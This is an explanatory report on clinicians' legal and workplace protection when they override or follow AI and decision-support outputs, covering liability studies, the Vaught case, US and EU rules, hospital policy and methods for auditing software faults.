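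When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted it more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one had no similar advantage over doctors who accepted it. Distrust of doctors who depart from standard care could explain the first result but not the second. Such a departure would normally count against a doctor, so the AI's recommendation seems to have roughly offset it.

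In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, an AI had also read the scan and had either found the problem or missed it too. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had found it, and 50.0% did when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

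These results show the double bind. Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right, but half or more would still hold the radiologist liable for agreeing with one that was wrong. Bernstein adds, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something an AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

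A rough calculation shows how this could distort a decision. Suppose a doctor cares only about avoiding blame and thinks there is a chance *q* that the software is wrong. Following wrong software carries a 50% risk of liability, and overriding software that was right carries a 73% risk. Overriding is then the safer choice for the doctor only when:

*50q > 73(1 − q)*

This means *q* has to be above 59%. If both kinds of error would hurt the patient equally, an override is better for the patient once *q* passes 50%. Between those two figures, the doctor is safer following advice that is probably wrong. The gap is fairly small, and the figures for an override may be different because the radiologists in the experiment had overlooked something, not deliberately rejected a warning.

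When participants learned that half of the scans the AI flagged were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. That would lower the threshold in the calculation to about 49% and almost eliminate the distortion. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that information about error rates softened the judgement. A hospital that measures how often its alerts are wrong is therefore collecting evidence that could defend its staff. More accurate software would presumably protect them less, which is reasonable because ignoring it is more likely to be a mistake.

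In 2026 the same group tested whether the way a radiologist works affects liability. Nearly three-quarters of participants found against a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the figure fell to 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The error and the harm were the same, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for taking more care. This further supports having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's, at least for serious decisions. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second review would help when the AI has also missed the problem.

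Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks the incentives discourage disagreement. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Radiology Business.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, extended the question to legal systems in which court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, decide who is liable. As their title indicates, they too conclude that following the advice can reduce a doctor's liability. The 2021 experiment's three authors also co-wrote this paper, so it is not a fully independent confirmation.

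These experiments are a weak guide to what happens in court. Participants read a short summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Many claims also never reach a jury. The two radiology experiments used the same invented case, as Penn State points out. The defendants were all doctors. A nurse is more likely to fear a manager or the licensing board than a malpractice jury, and experiments with mock jurors can't measure that fear.

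### The RaDonda Vaught case

Many nurses know that an override ended in a criminal conviction for RaDonda Vaught, who worked at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In December 2017 she went to get Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into the dispensing cabinet, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she couldn't find it, she used the override, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those that control breathing.

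She then missed several signs of the mistake. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent, and the drug was a powder she had to mix, whereas Versed is a liquid. She gave the injection and left. Murphey died the next day.

Vaught admitted the error immediately. The hospital dismissed her. The state nursing board at first took no action but later revoked her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but not of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation.

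Prosecutors used the override as evidence of recklessness. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet every day. If so, the override was ordinary behaviour on her ward, and the stronger criticism is that she didn't read the label on the vial.

Vaught's case is an awkward example for people who want to protect overrides, because her override was wrong. Unlike Adam Hart, who refused to give fluids, she used the override because she couldn't find a drug, not because she disagreed with the software. It let her skip a pharmacist's check that would probably have stopped her. So a hospital can't simply promise that nobody who overrides will face consequences. It needs to judge the decision to override separately from what the clinician did next. It also needs to correct its own part in the error, which here included a search that accepted two letters and a paralysing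 drug that a nurse could take out without a pharmacist.

The effect on other nurses is less certain than people often assume. The American Nurses Association warned after the verdict that prosecuting errors would discourage nurses from reporting them, and many nurses said publicly that they were afraid. These statements are good evidence that nurses were afraid, but only weak evidence that they reported fewer errors. To show that reporting fell, researchers would have to compare error reports from before and after March 2022, and the comparison would be hard to interpret because the pandemic and staff shortages were changing hospital work in the same period. It would be even harder to find out whether nurses became less willing to override, because they could have concluded from the case that they should avoid overrides, read labels more carefully or stop admitting mistakes.

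In 2024, Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from criminal charges over most errors, but not over gross negligence or deliberate harm. Its supporters cited the Vaught case.

### The Right to Override Act

The broadest American proposal is the *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced on 9 October 2025. The Senate sent it to its health committee. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

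The bill would require employers to let health professionals override "in a timely manner" whenever they judge, within the limits of their profession, that an override is appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override, and have a committee that meets at least quarterly and has at least as many non-managers as managers, including representatives of any union.

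An employer could not punish a professional for an override that met these conditions. The definition of punishment covers dismissal and formal discipline, as well as a worse rota, a poor performance review, a lost promotion or an investigation started in retaliation. This breadth matters because a manager can usually discourage objections without firing anyone, for example by assigning a month of night shifts. The Secretary of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and ten times that for repeated ones.

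The bill also restricts what it calls override data, meaning any data on whether staff followed the software's outputs. Employers could not share such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough for its members to be identified. They could still study how well the software performs. So a hospital probably could not copy Penda's ranking of clinicians by unresolved warnings if colleagues could identify one another's rates.

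The restriction has two exceptions. Employers could share the data when telling a patient about a decision in their care, and in any civil, criminal or administrative case involving malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law. The bill would therefore not reassure a nurse who fears that a dismissed alert will appear in a lawsuit. The second exception would be hard to draft differently, since an injured patient has a fair claim to see what happened. Hospitals should not tell staff that override records are confidential.

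A more avoidable weakness is that the ban on punishment covers only overrides, so a nurse could still lose her job for following a wrong output. The ban removes only half of the double bind, and it might even encourage staff to override when they are unsure.

### California's two bills

Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the output of a decision-support system. The bill would have let workers complain to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws.

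The final version of the bill created a right to override only indirectly. In April the bill would have required hospitals to tell staff that they were authorised to override, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) shows that by June the legislature had replaced that notice with a proposal that staff could ask for information about the software. The final version dropped that too. It kept a declaration that workers should be free to use their professional judgement, the ban on retaliation, and a clause stating that a hospital policy requiring staff to accept an output would not count as a duty they had to obey. That clause would have helped a nurse like Melissa Beebe, whose hospital required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override.

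The bill would also have limited the defenses available to developers and hospitals. Suppose sepsis software recommends a large dose of fluid for a dialysis patient, a nurse gives it, and the patient sues the developer. The developer might argue that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the software's mistake and the harm. AB 2575 would have banned this argument for developers and for hospitals that chose or installed the software. Developers and hospitals could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame, or that they themselves had taken reasonable precautions. The ban would not have applied to malpractice cases against the licensed clinicians who gave the care.

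The nurses based their case for the bill on their duty to speak for patients. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association, which co-sponsored it, told Capitol Weekly that alerting doctors to something harmful is part of a nurse's job. She also said that nurses often can't check an AI tool because they don't know what information it used. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* argued that companies should not be able to scapegoat the worker who used their tool.

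The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed AB 2575, according to Capitol Weekly. The hospital association's coalition letter, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), warned that workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override without review. It also argued that a hospital could be held liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a clinician's decisions. If a nurse ignored a correct alert and the patient died, the hospital might be unable to act.

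The Vaught case shows why this concern is serious, but the final bill addressed much of it. Legislators amended the bill three more times after the letter, and the version they passed still required workers to meet the normal standard of care and follow other written procedures. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse for failing to examine a patient before dismissing a sepsis alert, but not a nurse who examined the patient, found a dialysis catheter, withheld the fluids and called a doctor, even if withholding them turned out to be a mistake.

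The word "solely" may also have made the protection weaker than its supporters hoped. A hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for an override could have cited a second reason, such as lateness or incomplete notes, and the nurse would have had to show that this reason was a pretext.

The legislature passed the bill on 31 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to the summary of his message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He did not mention the clause on liability, so his view of it is unknown.

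The objection is partly right. The bill stated that the Commissioner did not have to rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. Yet when a hospital says it punished a nurse for poor care and the nurse says it was for the override, the Commissioner would find it hard to decide who is telling the truth without forming some view of the care. However, labour officials judge employers' motives in other retaliation cases, and a future bill could let them ask a clinical panel for advice.

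The veto left the law on retaliation unchanged, and California already prohibits hospitals from retaliating against staff who report patient safety concerns. National Nurses United therefore went too far when it responded, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence". A nurse who overrides an output may have some protection under the existing law if they report why, but probably has less if they say nothing.

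On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), the law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed staff can still use independent professional judgement when software informs a patient's care. It also forbids them to let AI alone perform any clinical task that legally requires a licence. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

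The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists this law under the heading "Empowering doctors to make the final call", but it also covers nurses and other licensed staff. The law's weakness is enforcement. Licensing boards can act against doctors who break it and can seek a court order when a breach amounts to practising without a licence, but nurses get no new way to complain if a hospital punishes them for an override. The hospital association took a neutral position on the amended bill, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*, which suggests that its members don't expect the law to change much. Staff can still cite the law, though. A hospital would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps if its protocol moved straight from an alert to a treatment and gave nurses no way to pause it.

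Another new California law affects overrides indirectly. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the governor signed limits on using AI in firing people. According to the governor's announcement, employers also may not rely only on AI for disciplinary decisions. A hospital could not let software count a nurse's overrides and automatically issue a warning, but a manager could still read the count and issue the same warning.

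### European and FDA rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the software rather than the employer. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Another article requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to give oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support. A nurse who has to find a doctor before pausing a treatment might argue that she lacks that authority.

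Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not protect anyone's job. The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report a breach of the Act, but overriding a wrong dose does not count as reporting a breach.

In January 2026, the US FDA revised its guidance on which decision-support software it regulates as a medical device. Software can avoid regulation if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on them. The new version is more lenient than the previous one towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

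This approach may increase the pressure on clinicians. If a company avoids regulation because a doctor can check its software's reasoning, the company can argue, when something goes wrong, that the doctor should have checked. AB 2575 would have limited that argument in California. The Australian prescribing experiment showed that people often don't check even when a reference is one click away.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Stops an employer punishing an override | Stops an employer punishing reliance on a wrong output |
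|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act | In the Senate, not law | Yes | No |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Yes, if the override was the only reason | Yes, if the reliance was the only reason |
| AB 1979 | Signed | Not directly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to medical devices from August 2028 | No | No |
| FDA guidance | Current, not binding | No | No |

None of these measures would have helped Vaught. She overrode a dispensing cabinet, which does not recommend treatment, and the two bills that deal with punishment restrain employers but not prosecutors.

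### What a hospital policy needs to cover

With no law in the table yet protecting both choices, most of the protection has to come from the hospital. A general statement that staff may use their judgement is not enough, as the answers from Hart's hospital and from Kaiser show. Staff need to know what they may do tonight and what will happen if they turn out to be wrong. A policy could be worded like this:

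1. *You may pause.* Any nurse, pharmacist or doctor may hold a treatment that software has recommended if they think it could harm the patient. They must call the doctor named on the screen at once and stay with the patient if waiting could be dangerous.

2. *We protect both choices.* We will not punish you for overriding software that was right, or for following software that was wrong, if you took reasonable care.

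3. *We judge what you did with what you knew.* Reasonable care means that you looked at the patient or the relevant data, acted within your role and told someone who could help. How the patient fared afterwards does not change our judgement of your decision.

4. *Some conduct is still a disciplinary matter.* This includes dismissing a serious warning without looking at the patient, entering a false reason, and skipping a check, such as reading the label, that would have applied without the software.

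5. *Punishment includes informal punishment.* We will not give you worse shifts, a poorer review or fewer opportunities because of an override.

6. *Your manager does not decide alone.* If anyone proposes to discipline you after an override, a panel from outside your department will review the case first. It will include someone from your own profession.

7. *We use override records to improve the software.* Managers will not receive individual override rates or use them in performance reviews.

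8. *There are limits to what we can promise.* Courts, licensing boards and prosecutors make their own decisions and may obtain our records. If they investigate you, we will pay for a lawyer who represents you and not the hospital, and we will give them a full account of any fault in our software or staffing.

The third clause matters most and is the hardest to keep. Suppose two nurses each examine a patient with a sepsis alert, see a dialysis catheter, withhold the fluids and phone the doctor. One patient recovers, but the other, who had a severe infection, dies. The nurses made the same decision for the same reason, so the policy must treat them the same way, even when the dead patient's family is angry and reporters are calling.

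The fourth clause answers the hospital association's main objection because it lets hospitals deal with careless overrides. It would also have allowed Vanderbilt to discipline Vaught for not reading the vial while treating the override itself as a problem with the cabinet. But hospitals have to apply the clause consistently. If everyone on a ward skips a step, punishing only the nurse whose patient died is unfair and leaves the step unchanged.

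Some hospitals will want to keep individual override rates, because a nurse who dismisses every alert may be a danger and a manager who never sees the figures can't help. As a compromise, a clinical reviewer outside the line of management could look at the cases behind an unusual rate. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, so the reviewer would refer someone to a manager only after finding careless decisions.

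The policy should also cover agency nurses, students and doctors who work at the hospital but aren't employed by it. They are the easiest to punish, since the hospital can stop booking them. An agency nurse will believe the policy only if it promises that the hospital won't do this without the same review employees get.

### Testing whether staff believe the policy

A signed form shows only that a nurse received the policy. A survey asking "Do you feel safe to speak up?" is not much better evidence that staff feel protected, because they may give the answer they think managers want, and many will be thinking of easier situations than an argument with a charge nurse at 3 a.m.

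A more useful question describes a case and asks for a prediction, for example, "A nurse on your ward examines a patient, withholds the fluids that a sepsis alert recommended, and calls the doctor. The alert was right, and the patient ends up in intensive care. What happens to the nurse over the next six months?" A second version should describe a nurse who gave the fluids when the alert was wrong. Someone from outside the hospital should ask the questions and report only grouped answers. Those asked should include night and agency staff, whose answers may differ from those of permanent day staff.

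Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If an interviewer asks 30 nurses chosen at random and none expects punishment, as many as 10% of all nurses could still expect it. That is too many on a ward where any nurse may have to stop a dangerous order alone.

The hospital should test its managers as well, because staff learn what to expect from them. It can borrow the method of the mock-juror experiments. Suppose 40 managers read about a nurse who overrode an alert with reasonable care. Their copies are identical except that the patient recovers in half of them and dies in the other half. If two of the 20 managers who read about a recovery would discipline the nurse, but nine of the 20 who read about a death would, they are judging the outcome and the policy is not working. Managers who know the purpose of the test may give the official answer, so it is best to mix this case with several others.

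A drill can test behaviour directly by having a senior colleague tell a nurse to follow a recommendation that is clearly dangerous for the simulated patient. Observers record whether the nurse pauses the treatment, how long that takes and whether the named doctor answers. They should then ask any nurse who gives the drug to explain why. A nurse who thought the recommendation was right needs a better way to check, but if the nurse wanted to avoid trouble, the policy has failed. Participants know that a simulation has no consequences, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

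The most convincing test uses real cases. Once a year, a reviewer from outside the line of management can list the staff whose overrides turned out to be wrong and compare their shifts, reviews and promotions over the following months with those of similar colleagues. A hospital will have few such cases, so the reviewer should also talk to each person, and phone any who have left to ask why.

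## Checking overrides and reporting faults in daily use

Once staff feel safe to override, a hospital needs to know whether they are overriding the right outputs. The override rate, the share of alerts that staff override, is the easiest figure to get from the logs, but on its own it is almost useless for judging this.

### The two-by-two table

Hospitals with the same override rate can differ in how often their staff make mistakes. Suppose two hospitals each record 1,000 alerts in a month, of which 50 are correct, and staff at both override 900, a rate of 90%. At hospital A, staff follow all 50 correct alerts and 50 wrong ones, so none of their overrides is a mistake. At hospital B, staff override all 50 correct alerts, and the 100 they follow are all wrong.

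| | Staff followed the alert | Staff overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert was right | Danger avoided (A: 50, B: 0) | Missed warning (A: 0, B: 50) |
| Alert was wrong | Needless or harmful action (A: 50, B: 100) | Correct override (A: 900, B: 850) |

Staff overrode 0% of correct alerts at A and 100% at B. A high rate suggests alert fatigue. Staff followed 5% of wrong alerts at A and 11% at B. A high rate of following wrong alerts suggests automation bias or compliance without trust.

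The log contains only the column totals, so someone has to read patients' charts to split each column into right and wrong alerts. Suppose reviewers at a third hospital with the same totals read the charts for all 100 alerts that staff followed and for a random 180 of the 900 they overrode. They find that 40 of the followed alerts and 2 of the 180 overridden alerts were right. Each overridden alert in the sample represents five, so the reviewers estimate that staff overrode 10 correct alerts in total.

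| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong | 60 | 890 | 950 |

On this estimate, staff overrode a fifth of the correct alerts, but the estimate depends on just two charts. Allowing for chance, the number of correct alerts overridden could be anywhere from 2 to about 36, which is 5% to nearly half of all correct alerts. Reading more charts narrows this range slowly. Starting from the harm is quicker, for example by listing every patient who developed sepsis and checking whether staff had overridden an alert in the previous day. This search also finds patients for whom no alert appeared, whom the table leaves out.

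Reviewers should use later test results to judge the alert, but not the clinician. An override may fall in the "missed warning" cell even if the nurse examined the patient and had a good reason to disagree. Two reviewers should read each chart without seeing each other's answers, because reviewers' standards vary widely. They should also compare a few charts with a source outside the record, such as the laboratory's files. If a chart contains another patient's creatinine, a wrong dose recommendation will look right to anyone who reads only the chart.

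### When staff override almost nothing

An override rate near zero can mean that the software is usually right or that staff are following its errors. If 990 of 1,000 outputs are right and staff override only the other 10, the rate is 1% and staff have handled every output correctly. But if only 50 are right, a rate of 1% means that staff followed at least 940 wrong outputs. They may have believed those outputs, had no usable override or been afraid to use one.

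The override log may also miss disagreement, because a nurse who closes an alert and gives a smaller dose may not be recorded as overriding it. The hospital can check by comparing what the software recommended with what the patient received. If the software recommended 2,100 ml of fluid and the pump delivered 250 ml, someone probably disagreed. The hospital can also compare shifts. If nurses override alerts only when a particular manager is off duty, they are probably afraid to do so when that manager is working.

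Zero overrides can also mean that the alert has stopped appearing.

### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

In 2016, Adam Wright and his colleagues described four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One rule reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working after the drug's internal code changed in another system, because the rule still contained the old code. A reminder to test children for lead stopped after someone accidentally edited the rule. An upgrade set off many false alerts. A fault in an outside drug classification system led to suggestions of antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients already taking one.

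Wright's team also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw at least one a year. The survey was small, and people with a malfunction to describe may have been more likely to answer. But updates and code changes happen everywhere, so there is little reason to think Boston was unusual.

In 2018, the team analysed 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites and found that user complaints were the most common way of discovering them. Because the study covered only discovered malfunctions, it can't show whether complaints catch most of them. Staff complain about pointless alerts, but few people notice when an alert fails to appear, so missing alerts were probably more common among undiscovered faults.

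A firing-rate chart, which plots how often each alert appears, can reveal some of these faults. Suppose an alert appears 40 times a day on average. If only chance affects the count, it will stay between about 21 and 59 on nearly every day, so a drop to zero after an update is obvious. A partial failure is harder to see. If the update silences the alert on one ward in ten, the average falls to 36, and no single day looks odd. But over 30 days the total falls from about 1,200 to 1,080, and chance alone would rarely lower it by more than 100. Real counts also vary with the season and the number of patients, so plotting alerts per 1,000 relevant orders is better.

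The chart is little help with rare alerts, which include some of the most important ones. A block on an extreme overdose might appear once a month on average. Even if the block worked perfectly, three months would pass without one about 5% of the time.

For these alerts, the hospital needs test patients, invented patients whose records should trigger a known response. After every update, someone orders 38½ antibiotic tablets for one test patient and an adult dose of dalteparin for a test child who weighs 15.2 kg, and confirms that an alert appears for each. Other test patients, whose orders should trigger no alert, are used to catch new false alarms. The Leapfrog Group, which rates American hospitals, runs an assessment of this kind. David Classen and colleagues reported that hospitals' average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018, which means the software still failed about a third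 of the test. Those results are old, but they show that hospitals cannot assume the software will give a warning just because it is able to.

Hospitals and clinics also have to find out which tools nobody else is checking. Some family doctors in England use third-party software that automatically handles laboratory results, including abnormal ones. NHS England (2026) wrote in a response to a coroner that these tools fall outside its digital safety assurance work.

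### Letters and referrals that disappear

Record systems also lose messages and tasks. HSSIB describes a hospital unit that failed to send several discharge summaries, the letters that tell a family doctor what happened in hospital, partly because staff were unclear about how to sign them off. The fault lasted about a year, until a family doctor contacted the hospital, which then found several near misses and one patient who had come to harm. Other family doctors told investigators they had known of missing summaries but had not informed the hospital.

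HSSIB's 2026 investigation found a similar risk in the NHS electronic referral service, which hospitals use to manage patients waiting for a specialist. According to *Electronic patient record systems* (Mitchell, 2026), the service removes a referral from a hospital's worklist after certain actions, such as accepting it or booking an appointment, and also after 180 days with no action. A patient overlooked for six months therefore disappears from the list staff would use to find them, and nobody gets a warning.

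An earlier interim report from the same investigation covered a service that lets family doctors ask a specialist for advice before or instead of making a referral. The service improved some patients' care, but it contributed to late and missed diagnoses where organisations set it up or monitored it badly. Problems with the referral software made these patients harder to track.

Firing-rate charts would not show such losses, but comparing the number of referrals received with the number accounted for might. If a hospital received 500 referrals and has booked 420 patients, returned 50 referrals and kept 20 on its waiting list, ten patients are unaccounted for. Someone should do this check every week, taking the number of referrals received from a source other than the worklist.

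Reactivating a patient's record may not restore its cancelled referrals, and staff may not notice. John Phillips asked for mental health help when he arrived at HMP Dartmoor, an English prison, in July 2022, and staff referred him immediately. According to the coroner's report, Lane's *John Philips* (2026), someone at his previous prison then probably activated his record there. In response, SystmOne, the record system at both prisons, deactivated his Dartmoor record and cancelled the referral. Dartmoor's staff soon reactivated the record, but the referral stayed cancelled and apparently nobody noticed. More than two months later, Phillips asked why he was still waiting. He died by suicide that October, and the jury found that the delay had not materially contributed to his death.

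Clinicians told the inquest that they knew the software behaved this way, and the prison's health care provider now checks for it. But in June 2026, no witness familiar with the system knew of any change to it. The provider's checks may protect its own patients, but other organisations across the country use the same system, and each would have to devise its own checks.

### Planted errors as a test of vigilance

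Counting alerts tests the software, but a hospital may also want to know whether its staff would notice a wrong output. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A hospital could similarly plant a wrong dose or diagnosis in the software's output and see who catches it.

Someone might act on the planted error. A false dose in a live record could reach the patient, and other software might copy it before anyone removed it. A nurse who catches the error also loses time with other patients.

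If a hospital plants test errors too often, staff may assume a suspicious dose is another test and deal with it less urgently. Suppose one output in 1,000 is really wrong and the hospital plants an error in one in 100. If staff spot both kinds equally well, ten of every 11 errors they find will be tests. Frequent errors also keep people alert, so the test would overstate how well they do when errors are rare.

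Hospitals should therefore plant errors only in simulations and sets of old cases, where no patient can be hurt. Radiologists can read past scans with a few wrong AI findings mixed in, and nurses can prepare drugs for a dummy patient. The hospital should tell staff that such tests happen, reveal the errors right after each test and report results only for groups. If someone misses an error, the hospital should ask what on the screen could have exposed it.

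These tests also need more participants than managers might expect. If 14 of 20 nurses catch a planted overdose, the true rate could be from 46% to 88%. A rise to 17 of 20 after a redesign would be encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

### A report from the bedside to the supplier and back

Most of the faults described so far were found because someone noticed something odd and spoke up. Whether the fault harms anyone else depends on what happens next. In this invented example, a nurse is preparing a twice-daily dose of enoxaparin at 2 a.m. when she sees that the patient's kidney function is 20 ml a minute, below the usual limit of 30 for that dose. The software should have warned her. She holds the dose and phones the doctor, who changes the order.

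She then has to tell someone about the missing warning. A report button on the screen could record the time, the order and the software version automatically, so she has to type only one sentence. There should also be a phone number, because HSSIB found that temporary staff at several organisations could not get into the record system. Its review, which examined 50 investigation reports in full, also found that some organisations took the lack of complaints as proof that the software worked, even though staff had few ways to complain.

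The report should go to someone on duty who can look for other patients at risk. In the example, an on-call pharmacist lists everyone taking enoxaparin whose kidney function is below 30. She finds six patients, two of them on too high a dose, and gets both orders corrected before anyone knows the cause.

In the morning, the digital team reproduces the fault with a test patient. The firing-rate chart shows that the warning stopped on Thursday, when the laboratory changed the code for its kidney results. The clinical safety officer asks pharmacists to check kidney function by hand and puts a notice on the prescribing screen saying that the warning is not working. England's safety standards already give hospitals a structure for dealing with such faults, including clinical safety officers, logs of known problems and a safety case, a document explaining why the system is safe to use in a particular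 setting.

HSSIB found that hospitals often did not follow these standards. One trust had only the manufacturer's original safety case for adult prescribing, although it had since extended the software to children. In a maternity department, a midwife listed the faults reported to the manufacturer in a spreadsheet on a device that the hospital's IT staff could not see. Individual faults may get fixed this way, but staff cannot tell from such a log whether another department has the same problem.

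The hospital then sends the supplier the exact steps that reproduce the fault. The supplier may reply that the hospital's own settings caused it, which is often a fair point because hospitals adapt this software heavily. The two should settle the cause later, since it is more urgent to find out whether other hospitals have lost the same warning. Only the supplier can ask all of them.

A reporting network can help when a supplier is slow or when each hospital sees only one case. ECRI, an American non-profit that works on patient safety, runs one. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the network began accepting reports of AI-related risks in August. The change should be especially useful for language models. A hospital that sees one false sentence in a chart summary may dismiss it as a fluke, but 20 similar reports from different hospitals would reveal a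 pattern. Each report needs to include the input, the output and the model version, because the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

The network's figures will not show how common AI errors are, because voluntary reports can miss most cases, as they did with wrong-patient orders. People cannot report errors they do not notice, and a convincing false summary is easy to overlook.

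When the supplier or the hospital has corrected the rule, the digital team runs the test patient again in the live system and checks that the warning appears in the chart. Someone then writes back to the nurse who reported the fault. The reply can briefly explain that the laboratory's code had changed, that two other patients were on too high a dose, and that the warning has worked again since Wednesday. She should get an answer even if she was mistaken, or she may not report a problem next time. A hospital can test the whole reporting process by sending in a dummy report at night and timing how long it takes before anyone looks for other affected patients.

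Acting on faults is a national problem as well as a local one. HSSIB found relevant recommendations or observations in 28 of the 50 reports, but few recommendations dealt with how hospitals configure and maintain their systems, and many of the same problems persisted from 2018 to 2025. HSSIB investigates cases where something may have gone wrong, so its review can show how reporting fails but can't measure how often, though this selection does not easily explain why the problems persisted. In December 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked for the timetable of NHS England's review of the issues HSSIB had raised. Health minister Merron (2025) answered in *Medical Records* that NHS England was not then carrying out such a review.

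### Deciding whether software contributed to a death

Reports of deaths can make a weak record system sound like the cause. On 28 September 2026, Catherine Wood, the coroner for Kent and Medway, published a report on the death of Adegboye Mukaila, a patient with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. *Trust linked to sickle cell death had failed electronic patient record standards* (Bone, 2026) reports that a response to the coroner revealed the hospital trust had not met the standards of the Frontline Digitisation Programme. In a response about a different trust, NHS England (2026) describes the programme as support for hospitals adopting record systems and trying to share information better.

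Failing those standards is a weakness, but it does not show that software played any part in Mukaila's death. A trust can fall short because its system lacks a function or cannot exchange data with other organisations. Neither would mean that the software gave a wrong output or that staff followed one, so this finding is not evidence of automation bias.

To link software to a death, an investigator has to show that the software changed what staff knew or did, and that this change affected the patient's outcome. In the Phillips case, the software very probably cancelled the referral, but the jury found that the delay did not materially contribute to his death. HSJ's *Newly installed EPR contributed to A&E death, warns coroner* describes a case with a stronger link, in which a coroner warned a trust that its new record system had contributed to the "preventable" death of a 31-year-old woman.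 For Mukaila, the useful question is whether staff would have known or done anything different with a system that met the standards.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

Staff can override or report a wrong output only if they can tell it is wrong, and relying on software may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence is the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell by six percentage points after their centres introduced AI. The study compared 795 examinations before the change with 648 after it, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

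But the cause may not have been lost skill. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found unaided before the change. The AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A better study would randomly assign doctors to start using AI now or a year later, and compare how both groups perform without it. Until someone runs that study, loss of skill is a plausible risk that hospitals should monitor, but the six-point fall is a poor estimate of its size.

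Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement as they introduce AI. If a department does one colonoscopy list in five without AI, its doctors keep practising, but the patients on that list lose any benefit the AI brings. For scans, doctors can avoid most of this loss by recording their own reading before they turn the AI on, or by practising on old cases. Trainees need more unaided practice than experienced doctors because they may otherwise never acquire the skill.

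Nurses and pharmacists need practice working without the software too. A nurse who has not worked out a dose by hand for two years will find it hard to challenge the software's figure. HSSIB found that training often failed to cover what to do when the record system is down. A drill for such a failure could fill that gap and give staff a reason to calculate doses, check identities and read charts themselves.

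Checking whether these efforts work takes a lot of data. A hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it to show reliably that adenoma detection had fallen from 28% to 22%. Few doctors do that many in a year, so a department can monitor its overall rate but should be slow to conclude from a few months' figures that one doctor has lost the skill.
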